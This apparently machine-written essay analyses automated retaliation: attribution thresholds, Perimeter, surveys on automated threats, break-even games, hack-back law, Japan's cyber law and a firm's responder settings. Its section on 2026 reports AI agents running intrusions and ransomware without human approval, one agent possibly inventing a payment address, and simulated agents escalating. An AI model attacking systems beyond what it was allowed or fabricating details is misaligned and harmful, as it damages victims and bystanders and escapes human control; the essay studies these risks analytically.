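Anyone who sets the confidence at which an automated responder strikes is choosing y, usually without knowing it. A threshold of 60% makes sense if the harm from hitting an innocent party is one and a half times the gain from hitting a guilty one. If the harm is nine times the gain, the threshold should be 90%, and at 99 times it should be 99%. A payments firm that could lose its largest partner through one mistaken strike probably needs a threshold near the top of that range. With a threshold below 50%, the responder could also hit two parties for the same attack.

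The more common mistake may be to compare the threshold with the wrong number. A detector that is right 70% of the time may report "70%" whenever it names Pike. After Marlow triples its attacks, the true figure is 44%, but a responder that goes by the detector's score will keep hitting Pike. Because the responder doesn't lower its suspicion of Pike, Pike can't use Marlow's attacks to avoid retaliation. But 9 out of every 16 strikes against Pike are for something Marlow did. An owner that wants this trade-off should commit to it openly, not end up with it by accident.

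A responder that does adjust needs current estimates of how often each suspect attacks and how often false alarms occur. If a fifth of the alerts that point to Pike were false alarms, with no attack by anyone, evidence that is otherwise 70% reliable would be only 56% reliable, which is below Harrow's threshold.

Confidence scores from AI models need particular care. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) measured the gap between models' confidence and their accuracy in extracting facts from threat reports. After further training on the task, the gap averaged 48 percentage points for the name of the attack campaign, and it had widened for every kind of fact but one. With a gap that large, comparing a model's score with a 60% threshold is close to meaningless.

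Accuracy has improved faster in systems built to identify attackers. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, named the right attacker in about 40% of test cases, while the paper's own, much smaller model did so in 84%. Current models may well do better than either. But even when evidence that is right 84% of the time points to Pike, the probability that Pike attacked is below a 60% threshold if Marlow attacks more than three and a half times as often.

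Attackers can learn a fixed threshold too. With Marlow at 30 attacks a year, Pike could stay at 19 and never face retaliation if it knew Harrow's setting. The best commitment in the model also depends on the kind of evidence, so a single threshold can't capture it. A designer could instead list the few kinds of evidence that an innocent party could hardly have produced and allow automatic retaliation only for those. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga describes much the same policy, which is to respond very aggressively when the evidence meets a standard of proof and with more restraint when it doesn't.

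### Where the assumptions may fail

In the model, the defender has a complete list of possible attackers. A real defender may not, and presumably nobody had listed the teenagers of 1998. Suppose Marlow, Pike and an unknown third party each attack Harrow 10 times a year, and the third party's attacks point to Marlow half the time and to Pike the other half. Harrow, which knows of only two suspects, would treat evidence against Pike as correct 70% of the time when it is correct only 47% of the time. A responder should therefore reserve some probability for an attacker who isn't on its list, although the right amount is hard to estimate.

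The model by Baliga and colleagues also has only one defender, with no internal decision-making problems. Alliances and industry groups have to agree before they act, so *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) adds voting rules to a model of deterrence. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that effective cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve, not technology. Baliga and colleagues deliberately leave out the question of resolve by assuming that the defender always wants to retaliate against a culprit it is sure of.

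A more serious gap for automated responders is that attackers in the model never retaliate. The policy essay includes an invented scenario of what could happen if they did. In it, Iranian operatives steal plans for a fighter jet while posing as China, the United States paralyses Chinese military networks, China causes blackouts around Washington, and an American missile strike kills two dozen Chinese coders. The theorems cover nothing after the first American response.

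Doubt might also slow such an exchange. Baliga and colleagues suggest that if the wrongly accused party can't tell who attacked it, it may not retaliate, and the misattribution would then stop the exchange from escalating. That seems more likely between governments than between responders like Harrow's and Tindall's, which strike back at whatever address the traffic came from.

The assumption that both sides update rationally is a strong one. The defender has to revise its suspicions correctly, and the quieter attackers have to notice that they have become less suspect. People may do neither, particularly when they are angry or have an enemy they prefer to blame. If a government blames the same rival for everything, the others are safe from blame and have no reason to respond when that rival's behaviour changes.

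The real cases support only part of the argument. Russia's use of North Korean addresses is good evidence that attackers want to shift blame and choose plausible culprits. It doesn't show that Russia would have attacked less if North Korea had been less active. Testing that would require comparing how often less prolific attackers struck before and after a more prolific one became active, using records that omit some attacks and attribute others to the wrong attacker.

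## Deciding whether to make retaliation automatic

A firm that has chosen a retaliation rule still has to decide whether software may carry it out without a person's approval. Most of the arguments for and against this come from writing about nuclear weapons. They only partly apply to firms, because a firm can usually survive an attack and go to court afterwards.

### How an automatic reply removes the gain from attacking

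A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Once an attack has happened, the victim may gain nothing by hitting back, and an attacker who knows this can discount the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a side can therefore benefit from giving up its freedom to back down, like a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

Suppose an attacker gains 20 from an attack and loses 50 if the victim retaliates, so attacking is worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below 40%. The victim can still retaliate after 60% of attacks, and when it can, it does so half the time. The chance of retaliation is then 30%, and the attacker expects to gain 20 − 15 = 5. If retaliation becomes automatic, the chance rises to 60% and the attacker expects to lose 10. If the victim instead makes sure it can always retaliate, for example with a backup system out of the attacker's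 reach, but still does so only half the time, the chance rises to 50% and the attacker expects to lose 5.

Either change is enough here, but protecting the weapons also lets a side wait before it fires, so its rival has less reason to fear a hasty strike. A side that expects to lose its weapons in the first few minutes has a reason to fire early, perhaps on an ambiguous warning. Automation alone doesn't remove that reason, because an automatic system that an attacker can destroy still has to fire before it is hit.

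Schelling also saw that retaliation can deter without being certain. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber can't credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but can move closer to the edge until the other gives in for fear of an accident. A machine that might misfire could frighten an adversary in the same way, although its owner would share the risk.

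### What Perimeter automated

The best-known attempt to guarantee retaliation is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in 1984, according to a KPBS radio interview (2009). *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how it seems to have worked. Officers would switch it on in a crisis. If its light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check for communications to the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time of about 15 minutes to an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

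In this account, a person still makes the final decision, but former Soviet officials disagree about the details. Some said the military investigated such a system, and possibly developed it, but never put it into service. Horowitz and colleagues note that these officials may have meant a fully automatic version. Others confirmed that Perimeter was active but did not make clear how much of it was automatic. The testimony comes from interviews for a 1995 study by a Pentagon contractor, which the National Security Archive published in 2009. Daily Kos (2009), a political blog and a weaker source, reports that the Soviets drew up plans for a system without the officers but decided this was too risky. It also reports that three or four men staffed the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one man with a launch button.

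The Soviets didn't tell the Americans about Perimeter. Former Soviet officers explained that the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders. With retaliation assured, a leader who received an ambiguous warning would feel less pressure to launch before losing the missiles.

Perimeter therefore supports the case for protecting the ability to retaliate more than the case for retaliating quickly. It passed on authority only after real explosions and a broken link to the leadership, whereas Tindall's responder acted on a burst of logins within two seconds.

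### Whether people believe an automatic threat

States have hardly ever publicly threatened automatic nuclear retaliation, so Schwartz and Horowitz used surveys. In 2023 they asked 800 people in the UK to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Everyone then read that Vladimir Putin had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike on Europe if NATO did so. Some were told that Putin would decide whether to launch, and the others that an AI system would launch automatically.

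People who read about the AI system put the chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than people who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to cross it, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 11%. But they put the chance of a mistaken launch about 13 points higher.

A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out the statement that the computer would have the final say. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was too small to be statistically significant.

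The researchers also surveyed 117 British members of Parliament, who thought a strike was about equally likely in both versions (39% for the AI system and 38.5% for Putin). But their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest, without direct evidence, that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

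These results modestly support the case for automation. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, but a real threat would usually be made under less favourable conditions. People may also behave differently in a crisis than they do when answering a questionnaire.

### Machine errors and lost time

An automatic system also retaliates when its warning of an attack is false. It may be impossible to test a nuclear warning system properly because, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, there are no data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack. Years of good performance in peacetime are weak evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) adds that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be sure its assessment is correct.

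The way a system presents its evidence can add to the danger. During the 1983 false alarm, Stanislav Petrov's screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had detected only a flash of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the conclusion would have been easier to question if the screen had shown him the measurement itself.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove these errors. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries made the final decision to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar and shot down two friendly aircraft. A fair comparison therefore counts only the mistakes that automation adds to the ones people would make anyway.

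Automation can also take time away from the other side. If Harrow's system replies within two seconds, Tindall's managers can't phone Harrow to explain a fault before the reply arrives. If they know this, they may decide that they need a fast system too.

### Jervis's two models

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two explanations of how conflicts start. In the deterrence model, an aggressor looks for weakness and attacks when it doubts the defender's strength or resolve. Its proponents often cite the concessions that Britain and France made to Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. The usual example is the outbreak of the First World War in 1914.

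The deterrence and spiral models predict opposite responses to automated retaliation. If the deterrence model is right, a rival that learns of the system will test the defender less often, and removing the system would lead to more attacks. If the spiral model is right, the rival will put its forces on alert, spend more on weapons and probably automate its own retaliation. Removing the system where the rival can see it should then reduce tensions.

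Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence that explicit threats can both deter people and make them want to arm. In the first survey, 54% of people would have supported crossing Russia's line after an ambiguous warning, but only 45% after an explicit nuclear threat. The explicit threats also made people more willing to significantly increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automated threats didn't raise support for higher spending significantly more than human-controlled ones did, so the spending result is evidence about explicit threats in general. A government watching only for signs of retreat might conclude that its threat had worked, because the other side's higher military spending would take years to have an effect.

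Automation can contribute to escalation without firing any weapons, as the Soviet computer program VRYAN did. It tracked the balance of forces with the United States and was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted their leaders' fear of an American attack, so the program's output reinforced that fear. In 1983 the Soviets reportedly raised the readiness of some forces because they feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was the start of a real attack.

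Jervis didn't think either model was right in general. Which one applies depends largely on what the adversary wants, and the two sides of a policy debate often disagree about that.

### A break-even test

A firm can compare the attacks that automatic retaliation prevents with the false exchanges it causes, in which an error starts a full conflict. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance of an attack each year, and an attack costs it 100. Automatic retaliation lowers the chance to 4%, which saves 6 a year on average. But it also adds a 1% yearly chance of a false exchange costing 1,000, or 10 a year on average, so the firm is worse off by 4 a year.

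The firm breaks even if the yearly chance of a false exchange is 0.6%. A false exchange costs ten times as much as an attack, so automation is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten attacks for each false exchange it causes.

If the rival faces the same figures and also automates, either system can start a false exchange that harms both firms. This table shows a firm's average yearly loss, compared with 10 if neither side automates. It leaves out the tiny chance of two false exchanges in the same year.

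| Yearly chance of a false exchange from each system | Loss if only this firm automates | Loss if both automate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 6 |
| 0.3% | 7 | 10 |
| 0.4% | 8 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 10 | 16 |
| 1% | 14 | 24 |
| 2% | 24 | 44 |

At rates between 0.3% and 0.6%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each considers only its own losses and not those its false exchanges cause the other side. Horowitz and colleagues similarly note that fast reactions in military automation might help when one side has them and do harm when both do.

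The saving of 6 also assumes that the deterrence model is right. Suppose instead that the system would raise a frightened rival's yearly chance of attacking from 10% to 12%. If the firm puts the probability at q that its rival is an opportunist whom the system will deter, its expected saving is 6q − 2(1 − q), or 8q − 2. With a false-exchange rate of 0.3%, which costs 3 a year, automation is worthwhile only if q is above 62.5%. At 1%, it isn't worthwhile even if the firm is certain that its rival is an opportunist.

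Some real attacks will still happen, and an automatic reply could make them worse. If one in ten of the remaining attacks grew into a full exchange that a person would have prevented, the extra loss would be 0.4% × 900 = 3.6 a year. The break-even rate would drop from 0.6% to 0.24%.

It is very hard to show that a system meets such a standard. A rate of 0.6% means one false exchange in about 167 years. A system with a rate of 2%, more than three times the limit, would still have an 82% chance of running for ten years without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.6%, a buyer would need a record of about 500 system-years without a false exchange. A vendor with 50 customers could collect that in ten years, but the record would help only if the customers' networks, and their rivals' systems, were like the buyer's.

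### Why one side's automation can make the other automate

With the original rate of 1%, a firm loses 4 by automating whether or not its rival has automated, so its decision doesn't depend on the rival's. That changes if slow responders suffer more against fast opponents.

Suppose a firm loses an average of 300 a year to attacks by an automated rival if it has to wait for a person to respond, because the attacks do more damage in the meantime. With an automatic responder, it still loses 100 a year.

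| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps people in charge** | 10 | 40 |
| **Firm automates** | 14 | 24 |

The firm now loses 4 by automating if its rival keeps people in charge, but gains 16 by automating if its rival does too. This makes the decisions strategic complements, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both firms keep people in charge and one in which both automate. A firm does better to automate first if it thinks the chance that its rival will automate is more than 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%. Both firms can therefore end up automating even if neither wants that outcome, which costs each of them 14 a year more than if both had kept people in charge.

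The pressure to automate can persist even if automation is more dangerous than expected. Two automated systems might set each other off in ways that an automated system and a person would not. Each firm would still do better to keep its system until such accidents added 1.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of a false exchange. At that point, each firm would be losing 40 a year, four times as much as when people were in charge.

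Protection can remove the pressure to automate. If backups and spare capacity keep a slow firm's loss from a fast attack below 140, the firm does better to keep people in charge even after its rival has automated. Horowitz and colleagues similarly expect that states confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike have little to gain from automating, while states that fear losing those forces may accept more risk.

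The decision to automate also depends on which error a state considers worse. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about a false warning of an attack, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real one. A state that worries more about missing an attack could find automation worthwhile at a false-alarm rate that a state more worried about false warnings would consider reckless.

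### The risk of a war at machine speed

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future*, had already compared this danger to the 2010 flash crash. Competing algorithms could interact in ways that none of their designers intended, and faster than people could understand. A stock exchange can halt trading, but no outside authority can pause a war.

Part of the argument comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that serious accidents are bound to happen. Matthijs Maas applied the theory to AI in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018), arguing that AI systems in competitive settings are prone to failures that spread quickly and are hard to detect or contain in time.

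Horowitz and colleagues explain how such a conflict could become nuclear. If automated forces could win a conventional war very quickly, a government might have little time to realise it was losing and might fear for its nuclear command. It could respond by giving field commanders authority to launch, automating more of its nuclear forces or striking first. They consider this a risk rather than a forecast, and note that automation could also give leaders more time by helping them interpret surveillance data.

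A policy of automatic retaliation may be hard to reverse. In an invented scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, leaders want to end automated border fighting but would look weak to their own citizens if they did. Ordinary military threats can create the same problem.

One reply is that governments have strong reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The consequences of an error are obvious, military bureaucracies dislike risk, and leaders don't want to lose control. In 2016 the head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew aboard the B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. Schwartz and Horowitz report that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command.

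This is reassuring about deliberate nuclear launches by secure states, but less so about other cases. A government that fears a coup may prefer automation because it lets a small, trusted group control the weapons. States are also likely to accept more automation in conventional forces, where one mistake seems survivable.

Another reply is that automation can't deter an opponent who doesn't know about it. Horowitz and colleagues compare secret automation to tearing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken without being able to throw it out of the window, so that the driver loses control without the opponent seeing it. In the original example, a secret system would prevent no losses and still cause losses of 10 a year through false exchanges.

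Revealing the system may not be enough either, because software is hard to demonstrate and easy to change. This also lets a firm bluff by announcing automatic retaliation while keeping a person in charge, hoping to deter attacks without starting false exchanges itself. But a rival that believed the announcement might automate in response, and the bluffing firm would then face false exchanges started by the rival's system.

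## Checking the analysis against automated cyber defence

Most firms face the question of automatic retaliation on their computer networks. Automated responses there range from blocking to counterattacking, so an analyst should first ask whom a response affects.

### Containment, disruption and counterattack

Containment acts only inside the defender's own network, as when software drops suspicious traffic, suspends an account or cuts an infected laptop off from other machines. Disruption takes away something the attacker uses but somebody else owns or hosts, such as a rented server, a web address or a hijacked home router. A counterattack enters or damages the suspected attacker's own systems. The flood that Tindall sent to Harrow was a counterattack.

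Containment rarely provokes anyone, because a blocked attacker loses only an opportunity. It sends no hostility outwards, so its reaction slope is zero. If Tindall had blocked Harrow's backup job, Harrow's responder would have had no flood to answer. Containment can still do harm. The two firms might have lost an evening's parcel orders, and somebody who wanted to separate them could pose as Harrow to trigger the block.

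Disruption can anger the owner of the equipment as well as the attacker, and it may harm other customers on the same server. A counterattack is the response most likely to provoke retaliation, because the other side's detector will register an intrusion whatever the reason for it.

### What is in use and what was only reported

According to Lawfare, a national security law website, many organisations monitor their own networks and block malicious traffic, which is lawful in the United States. Defenders can also set traps inside their own networks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects automated attackers to run into honeypots, which are fake systems built to attract intruders, and tarpits, which delay them by responding very slowly.

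Police and courts also carry out disruption, which may delay a campaign without ending it. *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI announced the seizure of seven internet domains used by hackers linked to the Chinese state. A judge had approved the warrant two days earlier. In 2024 the FBI had dismantled a network of more than 200,000 infected devices connected to the Chinese company involved in this case, but in March 2026 investigators found a server hosting one of the company's hacking tools.

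The best-known automatic counterattack system, MonsterMind, may never have operated. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked the US National Security Agency's documents, described it in an interview with *Wired* in August 2014. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, it could have retaliated against foreign attackers without human involvement. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that he worried it could misidentify the attacker. These reports rest on that one interview, which is evidence that somebody described such a plan but doesn't show that the agency ever switched the system on.

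### What American law allows

A US firm that hacks its attacker breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law firm Cooley explains in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) that the Act bars access to a computer without authorisation and lets anyone who suffers damage from a violation sue. Employees could also go to federal prison, according to Lawfare. A responder like Tindall's, which deliberately damages other people's machines, would expose its owner to both risks.

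People have proposed relaxing the ban since at least 2013. Some want Congress to revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships seize enemy vessels. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to do this in August 2025, but Congress had not acted on it when Bloomberg Government published *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. Senator Mike Lee proposed another in July 2026, according to his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*. Critics cited by Bloomberg Government warn of damage to bystanders and ongoing investigations.

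President Trump created a narrower exception on 12 August 2026. His memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), sets up a programme in which vetted American companies can spy on, disrupt or destroy the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two federal officials must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. If an operation exceeds its approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, the company must stop and report it.

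An automated responder that strikes within seconds can't meet the requirement for written approval. But the memorandum also tells officials to automate parts of the programme where appropriate. If software prepared most of the approvals, the officials might sign them as readily as the Patriot crews accepted their radar's mistaken signals.

The definition of a target is a bigger concern. A foreign group counts as independent of any government unless there is "clear intelligence" that it is part of one or wholly under its direction. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that this definition includes criminal groups with state support. If 10 of 100 groups secretly belonged to a government and American intelligence identified half of them, 95 groups would remain eligible, and 5 of those could bring a state into the exchange.

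In mid-October the government was moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Participants could face prosecution abroad, because a contract with Washington gives no immunity from other countries' hacking laws. Cooley also advises companies to prepare for retaliation, and warns hosting providers that they may not notice an operation running through their systems until something breaks.

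### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has gone further by giving its police and armed forces standing powers to counterattack. Its parliament passed two laws in May 2025, and the powers to enter and neutralise hostile servers took effect on 1 October 2026. Officers can act before an attack does any damage, even if it falls short of an armed attack on Japan, as The Record explains. According to Jiji Press's *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始＝警察・自衛隊が「無害化」* (2026), they might, for example, delete malicious software from the server. The police handle most cases, and the Self-Defense Forces join them in serious ones.

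A senior government figure compared the new powers to the ability to strike enemy bases, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). But an independent commission must give final permission for each measure, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*, so the Japanese system is not an automated responder either.

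Finding the right server may be the harder problem. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that 99.4% of the attack traffic Japanese agencies observed came from overseas addresses. The government's new powers to collect communications data should help it trace attacks, but they don't take effect until November 2027. For about 13 months before then, Japan can enter hostile servers without its main planned tool for identifying them.

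The new laws may not be an arms race, because countries that face the same criminals may adopt similar powers without reacting to one another. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* points out that China revised its law on mobilising civilians and their resources for defence 16 days after the American memorandum. Governments seldom write and pass a law that quickly, so the revision was probably under way already. Japan passed its laws more than a year before the memorandum, and *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Japanese government justifies its tougher line by the growing number of attacks.

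### Why cyber conflict between states has seldom escalated

The record of two decades of hacking between states shows few signs of escalating retaliation. There should have been several spirals if retaliation escalated as easily between states as it did between Harrow and Tindall. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Valeriano and Maness (2014) looked for cyber incidents between 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 pairs had any, and those incidents were limited in size and frequency.

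In terms of the earlier calculations, the product of the two sides' reaction slopes has usually been well below 1. For example, if each side answered three in ten incidents with one of the same size, the product would be 0.09, and most incidents would get no reply.

Public attitudes may be part of the reason. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) gave Americans descriptions of attacks that differed in the means used. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the effects were comparable. Respondents seemed to think that using physical weapons crossed a threshold, regardless of the damage.

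Erica and Shawn Lonergan offer an explanation based on the weapons themselves in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). To damage a particular system, a state usually needs secret access to it, which can take months to gain, so it may have nothing ready when it wants to retaliate. The effects of an attack are hard to predict and usually limited or temporary. Using the access also tends to reveal it, and the state then loses a source of intelligence. A cyberattack seldom does enough damage to justify a military response.

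This evidence is reassuring about governments, but the incident data leave out attacks that nobody discovered or disclosed, and the survey asked members of the public, not leaders. More importantly, people made the decisions in all of these cases and usually had days or weeks to decide against a reply, so we can infer little from them about software that replies in two seconds.

### What automated attackers did in 2026

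By late 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI agents to carry out large parts of an intrusion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations. It found that the tools made attacks faster and more numerous, but that attackers still used the same techniques and exploited the same weaknesses.

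The FBI warned about one of them, ARTEX, on 13 November. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (control over a system's most protected functions) in under three hours. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* adds that people with little technical skill could run several complex attacks at once. It also reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

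Running the agents is cheap. Most of the ARTEX installations that the FBI analysed used inexpensive Chinese models, and Amazon found a group that paid for its agents with stolen access keys, which the agents then used to look for more keys. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, told Help Net Security that this changes which targets attackers study closely. Skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but agents are cheap enough to use on an ordinary firm's forgotten websites and old software too.

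Some attacks now need little or no human direction once they begin. In July, the security company Sysdig described what it claims is the first ransomware attack that an AI ran from start to finish. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. According to TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, the agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. But it never saved the key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the files even by paying. The payment address in its ransom note appears as an example in Bitcoin documentation, and the agent may have made it up.

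Google described a separate tool that compared old and new versions of companies' code to find weaknesses, then built and used attacks without anyone's approval, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*.

### Which restraints AI weakens

AI most clearly weakens the restraint that comes from slow preparation. A team that needed two months to gain access could retaliate about six times a year. If it needed three hours, it could do so eight times a day. Losing access also matters less when it is easy to gain, so an attacker has less reason to save it for spying.

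But the three-hour figure may understate how long retaliation would take. It describes the fastest of the intrusions the FBI had seen, and an attacker who will accept any victim can pick the easiest networks to enter. A state or firm that wants revenge has to get into one particular network, which may be well defended. AI might help there too. SlashGear reports that attackers exploited more than 20 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with about eight a month a year earlier, but this count doesn't show how many AI found.

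Autonomy also weakens restraint by removing the person who might decide not to reply. Kreps and Schneider's respondents saw a difference between hacking and bombing, and elected leaders may take that into account. An automated responder follows its settings whatever the public thinks. Uncertainty about an attack's effects also restrains only an attacker that considers it. The agent that lost the key to its victim's files did permanent damage that presumably didn't help its operator, since victims won't pay for files they can't get back.

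Shared tools may make it harder to identify attackers. According to the FBI, a variety of malicious actors use ARTEX, so investigators can't distinguish a criminal gang from a government by traces of the tool alone. The use of a Chinese model doesn't show that the attacker is Chinese either, since those models are popular with attackers in general. But the agents tend to be noisy, which makes attacks easier to detect. In the attribution model, detecting more attacks without getting better at identifying the attackers can encourage attacks.

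AI has had less effect on how much damage a cyberattack can do. CISA found that attackers still use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, which suggests that each successful attack does about as much harm as before and that cyberattacks are still less destructive than bombing. A spiral in late 2026 would therefore probably consist of many more exchanges of the usual size. It could ruin two firms but would be unlikely to start a war.

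### Pressure to automate the defence

Faster attacks do make a good case for automatic containment. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system still takes an hour. John Harmon of Elastic, which sells security software, cites the company's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. In MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, he argues that defenders must automate as attackers have, with people overseeing critical decisions. Elastic gains from that advice, but the FBI makes a similar point. On 30 November it began a 90-day campaign to help organisations protect themselves, and its first recommendation is to "defend at machine speed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*.

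The measures CISA recommends do not require retaliation. They include removing unnecessary systems from the internet, dividing networks into separate parts and naming in advance the staff who may contain an attack. According to Mondaq's *Declassified*, the FBI's strategy includes tools for disrupting attackers remotely, but requires a court's authorisation to use them and keeps the bureau's AI agents under human review.

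### No documented exchange between automated responders

These cases were all attacks by one side, as was the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so none of them shows automated systems belonging to different organisations retaliating against each other. The closest evidence comes from a simulation described in a conference talk, *AI Escalation in Cyber Scenarios* (2025), which reported preliminary findings that competing AI agents adopted increasingly aggressive strategies.

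The spiral between Harrow and Tindall therefore remains a prediction. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence against it, because firms can seldom run such responders legally and would have good reason to hide one that went wrong. A short exchange might also look like an ordinary outage in both firms' records. If more governments license counterattacks, the conditions for a real case will become more common.

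### Checking one responder

Suppose Tindall has kept its responder and now wants to know whether the settings are defensible. The responder is triggered when one address sends more than 50 login requests a second, which happened 400 times last year. Real attacks caused 380 of these bursts, and faults at partners or customers caused the other 20. In 304 of the attacks, the traffic came through hijacked machines whose owners were not involved. The table compares striking back at the sources of these bursts with blocking them.

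| | Striking back | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the machine that sent the burst | Tindall's own connection to that machine |
| Reaction slope | 1.5 | 0 |
| What Tindall needs to know | whether the machine belongs to the attacker | whether the burst is an attack |
| How often the answer is yes | 76 of 400, or 19% | 380 of 400, or 95% |
| Mistakes a year | 324 | 20 |

The trigger is good enough for blocking but useless for retaliation, because it detects attacks without identifying the attacker. If the harm to Tindall from wrongly hitting a partner or bystander is 19 times the benefit of hitting an attacker, Tindall should be 95% sure that its target is an attacker before it strikes, but the bursts justify only 19% confidence.

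Lowering the slope would solve only part of the problem. If the most aggressive responder on the market also has a slope of 1.5, Tindall could cut its own to 0.6, which would bring the product of the two slopes down to 0.9. Exchanges would then die away, but the traffic would take 22 round trips to fall by 90%, and Tindall would still hit the wrong machine 324 times a year.

Tindall could argue that the mistakes are worthwhile if its responder deters attacks. Suppose one in ten of the machines hit by mistake has an aggressive responder of its own, and each resulting exchange does as much harm as ten attacks, as in the earlier break-even test. Tindall's responder would have to deter 180 of the 380 attacks a year to break even. The remaining 200 would lead to 160 strikes on hijacked machines, and the 20 faults would bring the total to 180 mistaken strikes. Those would start 18 exchanges, which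 would do as much harm as the 180 deterred attacks. Deterring nearly half of all attacks seems unlikely when attackers know that four out of five replies will hit somebody else's machine.

Blocking can also fail, because the agents in Google's report switch to a new address when a security system stops them. Tindall may therefore also need to isolate the server under attack. Suppose an unchecked intrusion costs 100,000, and isolating the parcel-tracking server for an hour while an engineer investigates costs 2,000. Automatic isolation then saves money on average if the chance of a real intrusion is above 2%. For the system that runs the sorting depots, where an hour's outage costs 50,000, the threshold is 50%. Tindall should keep these settings secret, because anyone who learned them could shut down its servers by setting off false alarms.

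Tindall can still try to stop attacks at their source. An engineer can send the records to the company that hosts the attacking machine, and the company can find out whether someone has hijacked the machine before switching it off.

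## Checking the analysis against automated trading and pricing

Unlike automated cyber responders, trading and pricing programs from rival firms interact constantly and leave detailed records. Most of them sell, bid or set prices, and few exist to harm a rival, but one firm's move can still give the others more reason to make the same move.

### Why selling spreads

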